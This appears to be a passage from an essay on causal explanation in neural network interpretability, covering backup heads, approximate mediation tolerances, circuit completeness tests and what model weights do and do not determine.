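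A more promising reply is to allow approximate mediation. We could omit a component if letting it respond, instead of holding it fixed, changes the measured effect by less than some tolerance. We could then leave out the many heads that respond only slightly to a given change. But small omissions can add up. Suppose ten backups each replace 9% of what the name movers contribute. With a tolerance of 10%, we could omit every one of them, although together they offset 90% of the effect.

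The tolerance therefore has to apply to sets of components, and there are too many sets to check them all. Wang and colleagues faced this difficulty when they tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full network and comparing the margins. The margins were similar when they removed randomly chosen sets or whole classes of heads. But a search that added heads one at a time to widen the gap found sets for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched for backups directly, and adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit reduced its measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

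Approximate mediation seems the best version of the rule for networks, but it is less objective than McDonald wanted because someone has to choose the tolerance, the range of inputs and the replacement values. In Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer, a connection mattered when its values were replaced with zeros but made no difference when they were resampled, so the choice of replacement values can also affect which variables the rule requires.

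### What the weights settle

Researchers can check a counterfactual about a network by running it again, whereas philosophers have to stipulate that an antidote would have worked. Once researchers have chosen which components to treat as variables and which replacement values to use, the weights determine every equation and every counterfactual. A test for causation such as Halpern's then gives a definite answer, although it may take too long to compute.

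The weights can also help locate missing variables. Using only the weights, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the main neurons write to the running total with the directions later components read. The comparison predicted fairly well which components would respond most strongly (a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models), but not whether they would oppose or reinforce the main signal.

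The weights don't determine which numbers belong together as one component. Ahmad and colleagues split each layer's output in two ways, by neuron and along directions calculated from the whole weight matrix. Both sets of pieces add up to exactly the same output. One set may give an explanation that is simpler or easier to use, but neither set misdescribes the network.

The weights also don't determine whether to let the other components respond. An engineer who wants to delete the name movers to save computation needs to know that the margin will fall from 3 to 2.8, because the backups will still be there to compensate. Someone who wants to know what produced this answer should hold the backups fixed and report the fall from 3 to 1.
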